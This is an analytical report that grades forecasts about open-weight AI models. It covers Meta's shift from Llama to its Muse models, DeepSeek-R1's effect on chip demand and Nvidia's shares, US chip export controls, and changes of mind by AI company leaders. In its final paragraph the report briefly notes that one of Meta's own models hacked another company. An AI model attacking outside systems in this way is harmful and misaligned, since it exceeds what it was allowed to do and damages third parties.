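Zuckerberg had expected Llama to take the lead in 2025. In early April that year, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, which could handle images as well as text, and previewed a much stronger one called Behemoth, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Meta described Behemoth as one of the smartest language models in the world.

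Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the response to Llama from users and in independent rankings "middling". Critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to standard tests, which would have inflated its scores. Meta then reorganised its AI laboratories. In June 2025 it spent $14.3 billion on 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*.

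Meta announced the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It was not a Llama model, and Meta did not release its weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that people could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and that Meta gave selected customers a private preview of an API. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index when the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, had 157.7. Meta had finally come close to the position Zuckerberg forecast for Llama, but with a closed model.

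Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters, can run on a laptop and carries the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta distilled it from the larger closed model. At the time, the newest Llama model Meta listed for developers was still the 16-month-old Llama 4.

On 15 October Meta also published the weights of a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that the model could run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model so far, a narrower claim than saying it led the whole industry.

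### Comparing Llama with Linux

Zuckerberg's comparison of Llama with Linux was partly about popularity, but Linux is also unusually hard for one company to control. How closely Llama came to resemble Linux depends partly on whether most people use it, whether outsiders improve it, whether its licence lets competitors sell it, and whether it could survive the loss of its main sponsor.

Llama became popular. Zuckerberg said in March 2025 that people had downloaded it a billion times, a figure PYMNTS repeated. But downloads can far outnumber users. A company that starts 50 servers a day, each downloading its own copy, adds more than 18,000 downloads a year. Counting derivatives, the altered versions that people publish, gives a better idea of which model developers build on, but one enthusiast can publish dozens that nobody else uses.

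Studies of actual use differ on which open model family leads. Llama was the most common family on the exposed computers that SentinelOne found, but in Dunivin's count of scientific papers its share was falling and Qwen was well ahead by 2026. Both results can be right, because a hobbyist may leave an old model running for years while a researcher starting a new project picks a newer one. Neither family is close to being as dominant as Linux is in cloud computing.

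Sernau expected Meta to collect "an entire planet's worth of free labor" because everyone was building on its design. Outsiders did contribute a great deal, mostly to the software and methods around Llama. Meta could learn from their methods, but it still had to train each new Llama itself, and it started over with Muse.

The programs that run models have come closer to the Linux pattern than the models have. Gerganov's work on running LLaMA on a MacBook grew into llama.cpp, a free program that many people help improve. Hugging Face announced that llama.cpp and two other widely used programs could run Muse Glimmer on the day of its release. Such software also runs models from Meta's competitors, so the tools that grew up around Llama made it easier for users to switch to other models.

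The Linux licence lets any company use, alter and sell the system, as long as anyone who distributes a changed version shares the changes. Llama's licence required the largest technology companies to get Meta's permission before using the models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the old Llama licences "janky" and welcomed Apache 2.0 as an improvement.

Meta did not extend those terms to its larger model. According to Financial Express's *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with revenue above $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Meta before offering the open Muse Spark to others as a service. Llama 3.1's limit of 700 million monthly users affected only a few very large companies, but a $20 million revenue limit would affect many ordinary hosting companies. DeepSeek's MIT License has no such limit.

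Llama did worst on independence, because nobody else produced a Llama 5 when Meta turned to Muse. Developers could keep their copies of Llama 4, so they were better off than customers of a closed model that its provider switches off, but few could have afforded to continue the series. *Life After Llama* reports that the change worried developers who had built projects on Llama.

### Open models as a class

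A defender of Zuckerberg could reply that Qwen and DeepSeek fulfilled his forecast even though Llama did not. Zuckerberg wanted open AI to win as Linux had, and by 2026 developers could choose capable open models from several companies.

The reply works only for his forecast about developers, which covered open models from any company. His prediction about the most advanced models was specifically about Llama, so crediting him with another company's success would mean changing the forecast after seeing the result. Doing so would not help his case much anyway, because the most advanced models were still closed.

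The evidence on developers is suggestive but incomplete. Open models' large share of OpenRouter's tokens supports Zuckerberg's prediction, but OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. The low share of Vercel's business customers running open models counts against the prediction, and the share of scientific papers relying on them is slightly under half. None of these figures covers the whole market, including developers who run models on their own machines. Testing the prediction would require a survey asking a random sample of developers which model they used for most of their work in the past month.

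His date was probably too early. He expected the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 to be the turning point, but about a year later open models still accounted for only about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens. Most of the growth came after that, when the strongest open models were Chinese. The leading open models in Epoch AI's data for spring 2026 came from companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 140.8, five points below a Qwen model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier.

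Llama may still have helped later open models gain users. It gave programmers a reason to build tools for running models locally, and companies a chance to get used to open weights. If this made Qwen easier to adopt, Meta deserves some credit. But DeepSeek and Alibaba had their own reasons to publish their models, and the models' low cost and good performance could have attracted users without Llama.

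Open models as a whole depend less on one sponsor than Llama did. If Alibaba stopped publishing, developers could turn to DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. But the supply still depends on these few companies' willingness to keep giving away expensive models, and that can change. According to Epoch AI's records, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service.

Llama's early popularity did not last, partly because developers can switch models easily. Moving a program to another operating system often takes a lot of work, but most language models take text and return text, so a developer can often replace one with another by changing a few lines of code and retesting. That makes it easier for customers to leave a closed model, as Zuckerberg hoped, and just as easy to leave Llama. It also counts against Sernau's belief that Meta would gain a lasting advantage by owning the design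 everyone was building on.

### Grading the two forecasts

Each forecast contains more than one claim, and the table grades the main ones separately.

| Forecast | Event | Size | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sernau, 2023: open models will overtake closed ones | Not so far; they follow within months | No forecast | No deadline | Mostly wrong; companies trained stronger base models |
| Sernau, 2023: customers will not pay for restricted models once free ones are comparable | Wrong for closed models in general; not yet tested where open ones have caught up | No forecast | No forecast | Not shown |
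| Sernau, 2023: Meta will gain most from open development | Wrong about a lasting advantage | No forecast | No forecast | Partly right; outsiders did build on Llama |
| Zuckerberg, 2024: Llama will be the most advanced model | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong; closed models led throughout 2025 | Not applicable |
| Zuckerberg, 2024: most developers will mainly use open models | Not shown | Not shown; the few figures conflict | Probably too early | Partly; Chinese models account for much of the growth |

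Sernau was wrong that open developers were already "lapping" Google and that large models would not be more capable in the long run. His memo would have held up better if it had claimed only that closed developers could not keep a long lead in capability. Open rivals need four to seven months to catch up, so the leading companies have to keep training new models to stay ahead.

Meta's revenue position was almost the reverse of what he expected. Nolan writes that Llama gave the company influence over other developers, while its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

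His forecast that open models would eclipse OpenAI's was also conditional on the company not changing its stance. OpenAI released its gpt-oss open models in 2025. Google, which he had urged to publish small models, has released several under the name Gemma. Both companies kept their best models closed. Sernau did not say how much openness would count as a change, so a supporter could argue that the two companies took enough of his advice to avoid the outcome he predicted. A critic could answer that they stayed ahead by continuing to build the giant models he had warned against.

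## What DeepSeek-R1 did to compute demand and export controls

Closed developers have stayed ahead of open ones partly by using more computing power. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made many people question how much computing power was needed. Some investors expected demand for AI chips to fall, and some policy analysts concluded that US limits on chip sales to China had failed. Both groups based their views mainly on the apparently low cost of training DeepSeek's model.

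### What the $5.6 million covered

The cost most people quoted was for V3, the model DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then trained further to make R1. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

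That sum covers one successful training run and excludes the earlier experiments and the extra training that produced R1. DeepSeek's paper was clear about this, but some accounts, including Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted*, gave about $6 million as the cost of R1 itself.

Outsiders can check part of the figure because DeepSeek published the weights. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. With V3's 37 billion active parameters and the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek reported, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, each chip would have done about 330 trillion operations a second, which is believable for the chips DeepSeek named. But outsiders can learn only the model's size from the weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *On DeepSeek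 and Export Controls* that nobody outside DeepSeek could confirm the number of tokens.

DeepSeek also had many more chips than the 2,048 it used for V3. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 60,000 chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

### Fewer chips or more

On 27 January 2025, The Dispatch's *AI's Emerging Paradox* presented the case for lower compute demand. It argued that R1 challenged the assumption that the best AI needs enormous computing resources. If a company could match OpenAI's o1 with far fewer chips, its competitors might have ordered too many.

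Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected lower prices to turn AI into "a commodity we just can't get enough of". He appealed to the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

Suppose an AI model needs 10 seconds of a chip's time to answer a question, and customers ask a million questions a day, using 10 million chip-seconds. A more efficient model then needs only 2 seconds, and the price falls by four-fifths. Demand for chips now rises only if customers ask more than five times as many questions. At 3 million questions a day, they would use 6 million chip-seconds, less than before, while at 8 million they would use 16 million.

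DeepSeek charged about 4% of o1's price for R1, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). If R1 also needed only 4% as many chips for the same work, customers would have had to use 25 times as much AI to keep the same number of chips in use. Some analysts thought DeepSeek was making little profit at that price, so the saving in chips may have been smaller.

In Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave two reasons to expect strong growth in use. First, chip companies such as Intel and Nvidia had grown rapidly even though computing had become far cheaper over 60 years. Second, reasoning models give better answers when they reason for longer, so customers could spend their savings on this.

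Amodei expected developers to put the savings from more efficient methods back into training. He argued that a developer able to build its $100 million model for $50 million would usually still spend $100 million and build a better one, and would keep doing so as long as a more capable model was worth the money.

Both executives had a financial interest in the answer. Microsoft was one of the world's largest buyers of data centres, and Anthropic needed investors to believe that expensive models were worth building.

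### Nvidia's worst day

On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, fell by nearly 17%. Lee put the company's loss in value at nearly $600 billion, and CSIS put it slightly higher. Sherwood News put the loss across the stock market at about $1 trillion.

Lee doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall in Nvidia's shares. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so its success was not obviously bad news for Nvidia. R1 had been out for a week, and V3's low cost had been public since December. He thought it more likely that somebody had tipped off traders about Donald Trump's plan to put tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that day. Nvidia's shares did not fall again after the announcement, which suggested that traders had already allowed for it. Lee acknowledged that he could not prove this.

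The week's delay is less puzzling than he suggests, because many investors may only just have heard of DeepSeek. He also reports that more than a million people downloaded its app that weekend, taking it past ChatGPT in Apple's rankings. The tariff theory also doesn't easily explain why AMD, a competitor whose chips also come from Taiwan, fell by only 6%, about a third as much as Nvidia. A tariff would have threatened both companies, but doubts about AI spending would hurt Nvidia most, because it has about 90% of the market for AI chips.

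DeepSeek therefore probably caused much of the fall, though nobody has shown how much. The fall reflected a forecast by traders, and many of them soon changed their minds. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that includes Nvidia, recovered its losses within days. A year later, Sherwood News reported that Nvidia was up 60% since the scare. If that is measured from the price after the fall, the shares were about a third above their price before it.

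### Chip sales after R1

Nvidia's sales grew even faster than its share price. In the table below, the 2024 figures come from growth rates Nvidia reported a year later, and the 2026 figures come from the results it published that November.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Revenue from data centres |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, before R1 | About $35 billion | About $31 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion |
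| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion |

Its largest customers also spent more. After R1's release, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend nearly 50% more on chips and data centres in 2025 than in 2024, according to CSIS. The Financial Times counted about $410 billion in capital spending by the four companies in 2025 and about $725 billion in their plans for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI.

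Predictions that demand for chips would collapse were wrong, but that does not prove that R1 raised demand. In the earlier example, chip use rose from 10 million chip-seconds to 16 million after the price cut. Suppose the number of questions would have doubled even at the old price. Without the better model, customers would then have used 20 million chip-seconds, so the model reduced demand by 4 million chip-seconds even though total use rose.

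Some evidence suggests that spending rose because of R1. The price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips from Amazon jumped soon after the release, and CSIS attributes this to customers who wanted to run DeepSeek's open-weight models there. R1 also put pressure on competitors. Elon Musk's xAI said it would add similar reasoning to its next model, and reasoning uses a lot of computing power. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months before R1, and other developers were already working on their own.

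It is also possible that spending rose despite R1. DeepSeek explained its methods in detail, and American companies adopted some of them. Those companies may have needed fewer chips for a given task, while growth elsewhere outweighed the saving.

Most of the increase, though, probably had little to do with R1. Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* concluded that the release caused "no changes in investment trends". Nvidia's sales are also a poor guide to small changes in demand because, according to CSIS, the company had had more willing buyers than it could supply since 2022. If a tenth of them had dropped out because of R1, the rest could have bought those chips, and Nvidia's revenue would have been the same.

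To settle this, researchers would need the spending plans that the four companies drew up before 20 January 2025. If the totals barely changed in the following months, R1 had little effect on them. To test the Jevons argument, they could compare AI services that cut their prices sharply with similar services that did not, and measure how much chip time each used before and after the cuts.

### When DeepSeek got its chips

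The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The restrictions applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Officials assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip for China that stayed within one of the limits.

It took far less time. Nvidia's chips contain tiny fuses that let the company switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses to slow the connections on its A100 chip without reducing its processing power, and sold the result in China as the A800. Its H800, a version of the newer H100 with slower connections, needed only minor redesign.

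Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in roughly that period exceeded $9 billion, though not all of them were for AI.

| Chip | DeepSeek's stock, as estimated by SemiAnalysis | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2022; DeepSeek's parent had bought its chips by mid-2022 |
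| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Designed for later rules; still legal in early 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never legal in China |

SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and DeepSeek said it trained V3 only on H800s. CSIS finds that believable because many of DeepSeek's methods are designed to get around slow connections between chips. If DeepSeek did have H100s, somebody had probably smuggled them. But by these estimates, DeepSeek could have bought five-sixths of its chips legally.

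### What R1 seemed to prove about the controls

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University told GZERO Media that necessity was "the mother of invention". On this view, the controls had failed to hold back Chinese companies.

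RAND thought R1 had exposed gaps in the export controls. DeepSeek had bought its A100s before the controls took effect and trained V3 on a chip that the first version of the controls didn't cover. If the government had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to rely on the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. RAND also rejected the argument that a shortage of chips made researchers more inventive, because small start-ups would then have been leading the field.

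CSIS agreed that the first rules were flawed but said the controls had still hurt DeepSeek. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never held it back and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS also asked how far ahead China might have been without the controls. Nvidia could not meet demand, so most of the chips it might have sold to China would otherwise have gone to American customers.

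Amodei went further and argued that R1 made the controls more important. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) took the same view. Amodei's argument began with the cost of V3, which he thought was unsurprising.

Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was not as good. He put it about a factor of two lower on the cost curve, so about one-eighth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost would have been normal. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost $30 million, for example, V3 would have been on trend at about $3.8 million, less than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported. He concluded that DeepSeek had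 come close to American models 7 to 10 months older "for a good deal less cost", but had not beaten the trend.

RAND's figures support his estimate of the trend. Better methods had halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, and better chips had halved the cost of computing every two years. Together, they halved the cost of a given result about twice a year, which is a fourfold annual fall.

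DeepSeek looks more impressive when compared with Llama. Lee reports an estimate of 30 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, about ten times as many as V3 used, and he did not think Llama was obviously better. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B only five months before V3, and at Amodei's rate, costs should have fallen by less than half in that time. Meta may have used its chips less efficiently than Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check because Amodei would not give an exact cost for his own model.

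Even if V3 was on trend, that does not show that the controls mattered more. Suppose one company has 200,000 chips, another has 50,000, and both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do. The first company gains four times as much computing power as the second, but the ratio between them is still four to one.

Lee and Amodei also disagreed about the purpose of the controls. Falling costs make it harder to keep China from ever building a particular military system. If training costs fall fourfold each year, a model that costs $100 million to train will cost about $6 million two years later. Lee therefore thought it implausible that the United States could deny China's military the chips it needed. If the aim is to stay ahead, the controls can still work, because the leader can use the same savings to build something better.

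Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could prevent China from getting that many. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips, but not $10 billion or $100 billion. He also wrote that even a temporary American lead might become lasting if AI helped to build better AI.

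### DeepSeek's computing shortage

DeepSeek kept releasing models but kept running short of computing power. It had already temporarily stopped accepting new users in early 2025. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of chips was far more likely.

When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its researchers wrote that closed models were improving at "a significantly steeper rate" than open ones. They attributed part of the difference to having less computing power for training. They were in a good position to know, though a chip shortage is also a convenient explanation for falling behind. Epoch AI's measurements suggest that the gap between open and closed models grew by only about a month.

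By late 2026 DeepSeek was training its next main model, V5, on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. In mid-November it began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free computing power for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba said shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

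Huawei could not easily fill the gap, because it planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted. Many went to a data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, which has only about 7% of the computing power of the biggest American one. If V5 turns out well, it will show that a developer can train a leading model on Chinese chips, but not that China can make enough of them for all its developers.

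### American policy since R1

The United States eased its limits on chip sales to China in January 2026, before tightening its rules again. The Trump administration approved exports of Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's best chips, but China in effect blocked imports of it to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reported.

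Chinese companies also rented advanced chips in other countries, which U.S. export controls did not clearly forbid. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that machines rented abroad supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

In November 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, issued a rule on renting access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licences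 for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The rule's effects appeared quickly. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said its next model might take longer to develop, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Moonshot AI gave up a $150 million deal to rent a data centre in Indonesia. Reuters reported that the rule could delay GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release in November, until 2027.

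R1 doesn't seem to have caused these changes. The easing came a year after its release, and the rule on renting followed a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, which rented computing power to Chinese firms. Both sides of the debate used R1 as an example but drew opposite lessons from it.

### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | Event | Size | Date | Cause |
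|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, January 2025: cheaper models will reduce demand for chips | Wrong so far | No forecast | No forecast | Not applicable |
| Nadella, January 2025: lower prices will raise total use | Right | No forecast | No forecast | Not shown |
| Amodei, January 2025: developers will spend their savings on better models | Right that spending would rise | No forecast | No forecast | Plausible; not shown |
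| Brookings, January 2025: controls may be speeding up China's AI | Not shown | No forecast | No forecast | Not shown |
| RAND, February 2025: controls will hold China back more as they take effect | Partly right; developers report shortages and delays | No forecast | No forecast | Partly supported |
| Amodei, January 2025: well-enforced controls can keep China from getting millions of chips | Still open | Still open | Not due until the end of 2027 | Still open |

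Amodei's last forecast is hard to grade partly because it applies only to well-enforced controls. The Institute for Progress estimated that by late 2026 nearly half of China's AI computing power came from smuggled chips or rented foreign machines. A critic could take this as proof that controls don't work, while Amodei could reply that nobody had properly enforced them. The smuggling counts against his confidence that the controls were already closing their loopholes. But the estimate doesn't show whether smuggling had passed the $10 billion he thought would be hard to hide, because it is a share of computing power, not a dollar value.

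### Why the export-control dispute is still open

Nobody can observe how China's AI companies would have done without the export controls. They have stayed only about six months behind American companies. The controls seem to have failed if they were meant to stop Chinese companies, but they might have succeeded if those companies would otherwise have caught up. The controls have also changed so often, and let so much through, that the record since 2022 is weak evidence of how a strict version would work.

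The rule on renting offers a better test, because it cut off a large source of computing power on a known date and affected some companies more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stocks of Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are more exposed to the rule. Researchers could measure how far each group's models are behind the best American ones now and again at the end of 2027. If the more exposed companies went from six months behind to ten, and the others from six to seven, the extra three months would be a rough estimate of how far losing access set them back.

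The estimate would need correcting, because the larger companies also have more money and because American developers began stopping Chinese companies from training on their models' answers at about the same time. The same comparison could test the argument from necessity, which holds that scarcity makes engineers more efficient. If that is true, the computing power needed to reach a given score should fall faster at the exposed companies than at companies with plenty of chips.

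It will take longer to find out whether the controls helped China's chip industry. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, so analysts would have to compare actual production with what its companies were planning before the controls began. They would also have to measure the computing power those chips provide, since China could reach 90% by buying fewer foreign chips without making many more of its own.

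## How developers and critics changed their minds

Many of these forecasts remain unsettled, but several people involved in the releases have since said they were wrong. Unlike outsiders, they know what their companies feared and expected at the time. Most also work for companies that gain or lose from what the public believes about open models.

A confession of error is stronger evidence when the speaker has little to gain from it. Suppose open release seems 50% likely to be safe, and the head of a company announces that it is. If he would say so 80% of the time when it was true and, because a competitor had forced him to publish, 60% of the time when it was false, his announcement raises the probability only to 57%. If someone with no stake would say so 80% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, their announcement raises it to 89%.

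### Clark on GPT-2

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, told Congress that June that the staged release was a prototype for responsible behaviour, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. He left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) describes him as an early supporter of government regulation of large models, so in his June 2024 retrospective he was partly criticising his own side.

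Clark wrote that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, including the useful applications it had predicted, such as writing assistants and better translation, but mostly much later and with much better models. OpenAI had thought the harms were imminent and significant. They turned out to be further off and, in his view, less serious so far, since the internet "still has integrity". CopyCop's use of Llama 3 supports him on timing, but nobody has measured the total harm well enough to check his claim about severity.

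He thought the most disruptive use of language models was probably low-grade content that people produced to make money online. OpenAI had listed only malicious uses and missed this one. Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn a similar distinction 15 months earlier, and Howard had warned in 2019 that machine-written prose could drown out everything else. OpenAI had therefore mainly failed to foresee the motive, since others had already predicted the volume of such text.

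Clark thought OpenAI made some of the mistakes because it had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, when few organisations have that much skill and money. He thought annoying and disruptive uses had spread as simple interfaces such as ChatGPT appeared, and that abuse of fake images had grown in the same way. His criticism may be a little harsh, since by November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues were also considering attackers with little skill.

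If ease of use matters this much, publishing the weights of a model that few people could run would do little harm at first. But outsiders can build an easy-to-use interface once they have the weights, as they did for Stable Diffusion.

He also thought OpenAI had run too few experiments. He found its comparison of GPT-2's news articles with real ones useful, but it had run no experiments to support its warning about impersonation. His own essay also gives evidence for some claims and not for others.

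| Clark's claim | What he offers in support |
|---|---|
| The listed misuses happened, mostly later and with better models | His own judgement, without cases |
| Low-grade content for money was the most disruptive use | No figures; he writes "probably" |
| OpenAI imagined attackers as capable as itself | His memory of how OpenAI reasoned |
| Disruptive uses grew as the technology became easier to use | Examples of simple interfaces, without counts of misuse |
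| Withholding GPT-2 encouraged people to copy it | The names of three similar models |
| Fewer people would have copied it if OpenAI had published it | Nothing further; he calls it "my suspicion" |
| Nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so fast | A rough calculation of training costs |

The experience changed his views on policy. He now favored a few measures that would be useful however AI developed over ambitious ones designed for a single imagined future. He argued that governments rarely give up powers once they have them, and cited the American nuclear regulator's apparent effect on reactor building as a caution. He increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, make large open models harder to deploy, or halt AI development worldwide. He still supported one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor what AI can do and how it spreads.

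Licensing would have burdened Anthropic, so his opposition to it served his employer's interests. His opposition to limits on open models is more credible, because free models compete with Anthropic's paid ones. He also left open the possibility of changing his mind again. He wrote that governments might need to take significant action if models kept improving as he expected, and that he was unsure whether anyone had worked out how much freedom would be lost as a result.

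### Two reversals at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, rejected the company's past approach of openly sharing research in March 2023, the day after it announced GPT-4. OpenAI had promised at its founding in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others. Asked why it had changed, Sutskever told The Verge, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*).

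He was defending more secrecy than OpenAI had used for GPT-2. OpenAI had published GPT-2's method, but for GPT-4 it withheld the model's size, training data and training method as well as the weights.

Sutskever gave two reasons, competition and safety, and said that safety was "not yet as salient". He said GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, and many companies wanted to do the same. He expected that it would one day be easy to cause great harm with such models, but he cited no harm from an existing one. A month later, according to Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said that the models of the time were not that capable. He accepted that openness keeps power from concentrating among AI's builders, but still thought open-sourcing powerful future models would be irresponsible.

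By his own account, commercial pressure was the main reason for secrecy in 2023, and the safety argument was a forecast. He also predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. That prediction was wrong as worded, because more than three years later OpenAI had published gpt-oss and governments, companies and researchers still disagreed about open models.

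Sam Altman then reversed the judgement. When someone asked him about releasing model weights during a public question session on Reddit on 31 January 2025, he replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that the matter was not the company's highest priority. Many reports shortened his answer, but Willison (2025) includes this part.

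DeepSeek had released R1 eleven days earlier. Slashdot's *Sam Altman* quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI was trying to counter the impression that it was losing ground to Chinese companies. It was also trying to improve its relations with Washington and reportedly preparing a very large fundraising round, according to the same report. The Decoder reported that Altman said in the same session that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years. A company with a smaller lead gives up less by publishing a model that competitors can nearly match.

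Altman offered no evidence that open models had proved safer than expected. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss came later, so they cannot have prompted the remark. The timing suggests that DeepSeek prompted it, but Altman also said OpenAI was already discussing the question, and he didn't say when those discussions had begun.

Sutskever and Altman disagree less than it seems. Sutskever was mainly worried about powerful future models, and OpenAI kept its best models closed when it later published gpt-oss. Altman delayed that release for more safety tests. A company can publish its weaker models and withhold its strongest without contradicting itself, though neither man described the policy that way.

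### Zuckerberg's caution and return

Mark Zuckerberg argued for openness in July 2024 but allowed for an exception, saying on a podcast that year that it might not be safe to open-source AI after a significant change in its abilities (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

On 30 July 2025 he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, was "now in sight". He based this on early signs that Meta's AI systems were improving themselves. On a call with investors that day, he gave the example of teams that had adapted Llama 4 to build agents that helped improve Facebook's algorithm, though only on a small scale. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The signs he cited were new evidence about what AI could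 do, but not about harm from published weights.

An analyst on the call asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking about open source had changed. He said not particularly, since Meta had never published everything, according to the transcript (Meta, 2025). He added that some models were becoming too large for most people to use, so publishing them might primarily help competitors, an argument he had not made in his 2024 letter.

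Llama 3.1 405B was already too large for most people to run when Zuckerberg released it, so size alone can't explain why he changed his mind. Meta's circumstances had changed more. Llama 4 had disappointed users that spring, and Meta now expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion for the year, about $30 billion more than in 2024 at the midpoint. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, and that could still be true in 2025 even if he had become less willing to share expensive work with companies he was trying to overtake.

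By August 2026 he was arguing that superintelligence was a reason to distribute AI more widely. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. He applied the same reasoning to hacking. He wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

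The lawyer example works only if the two sides can cancel each other out. A court has a judge, fixed rules and time for both sides to answer, but a second copy of the model would not provide any of these to someone attacked with an engineered virus. Zuckerberg treated biology separately, and wanted tighter controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. He noted that criminals had long been able to make harmful compounds but had rarely done so. If harmful examples began to emerge, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy".

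Zuckerberg's evidence on hacking was stronger. He noted that companies such as Hugging Face had recently used open models to deal with security incidents. But *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company. If safety evidence had driven his caution in 2025, that incident was a reason to be more cautious.

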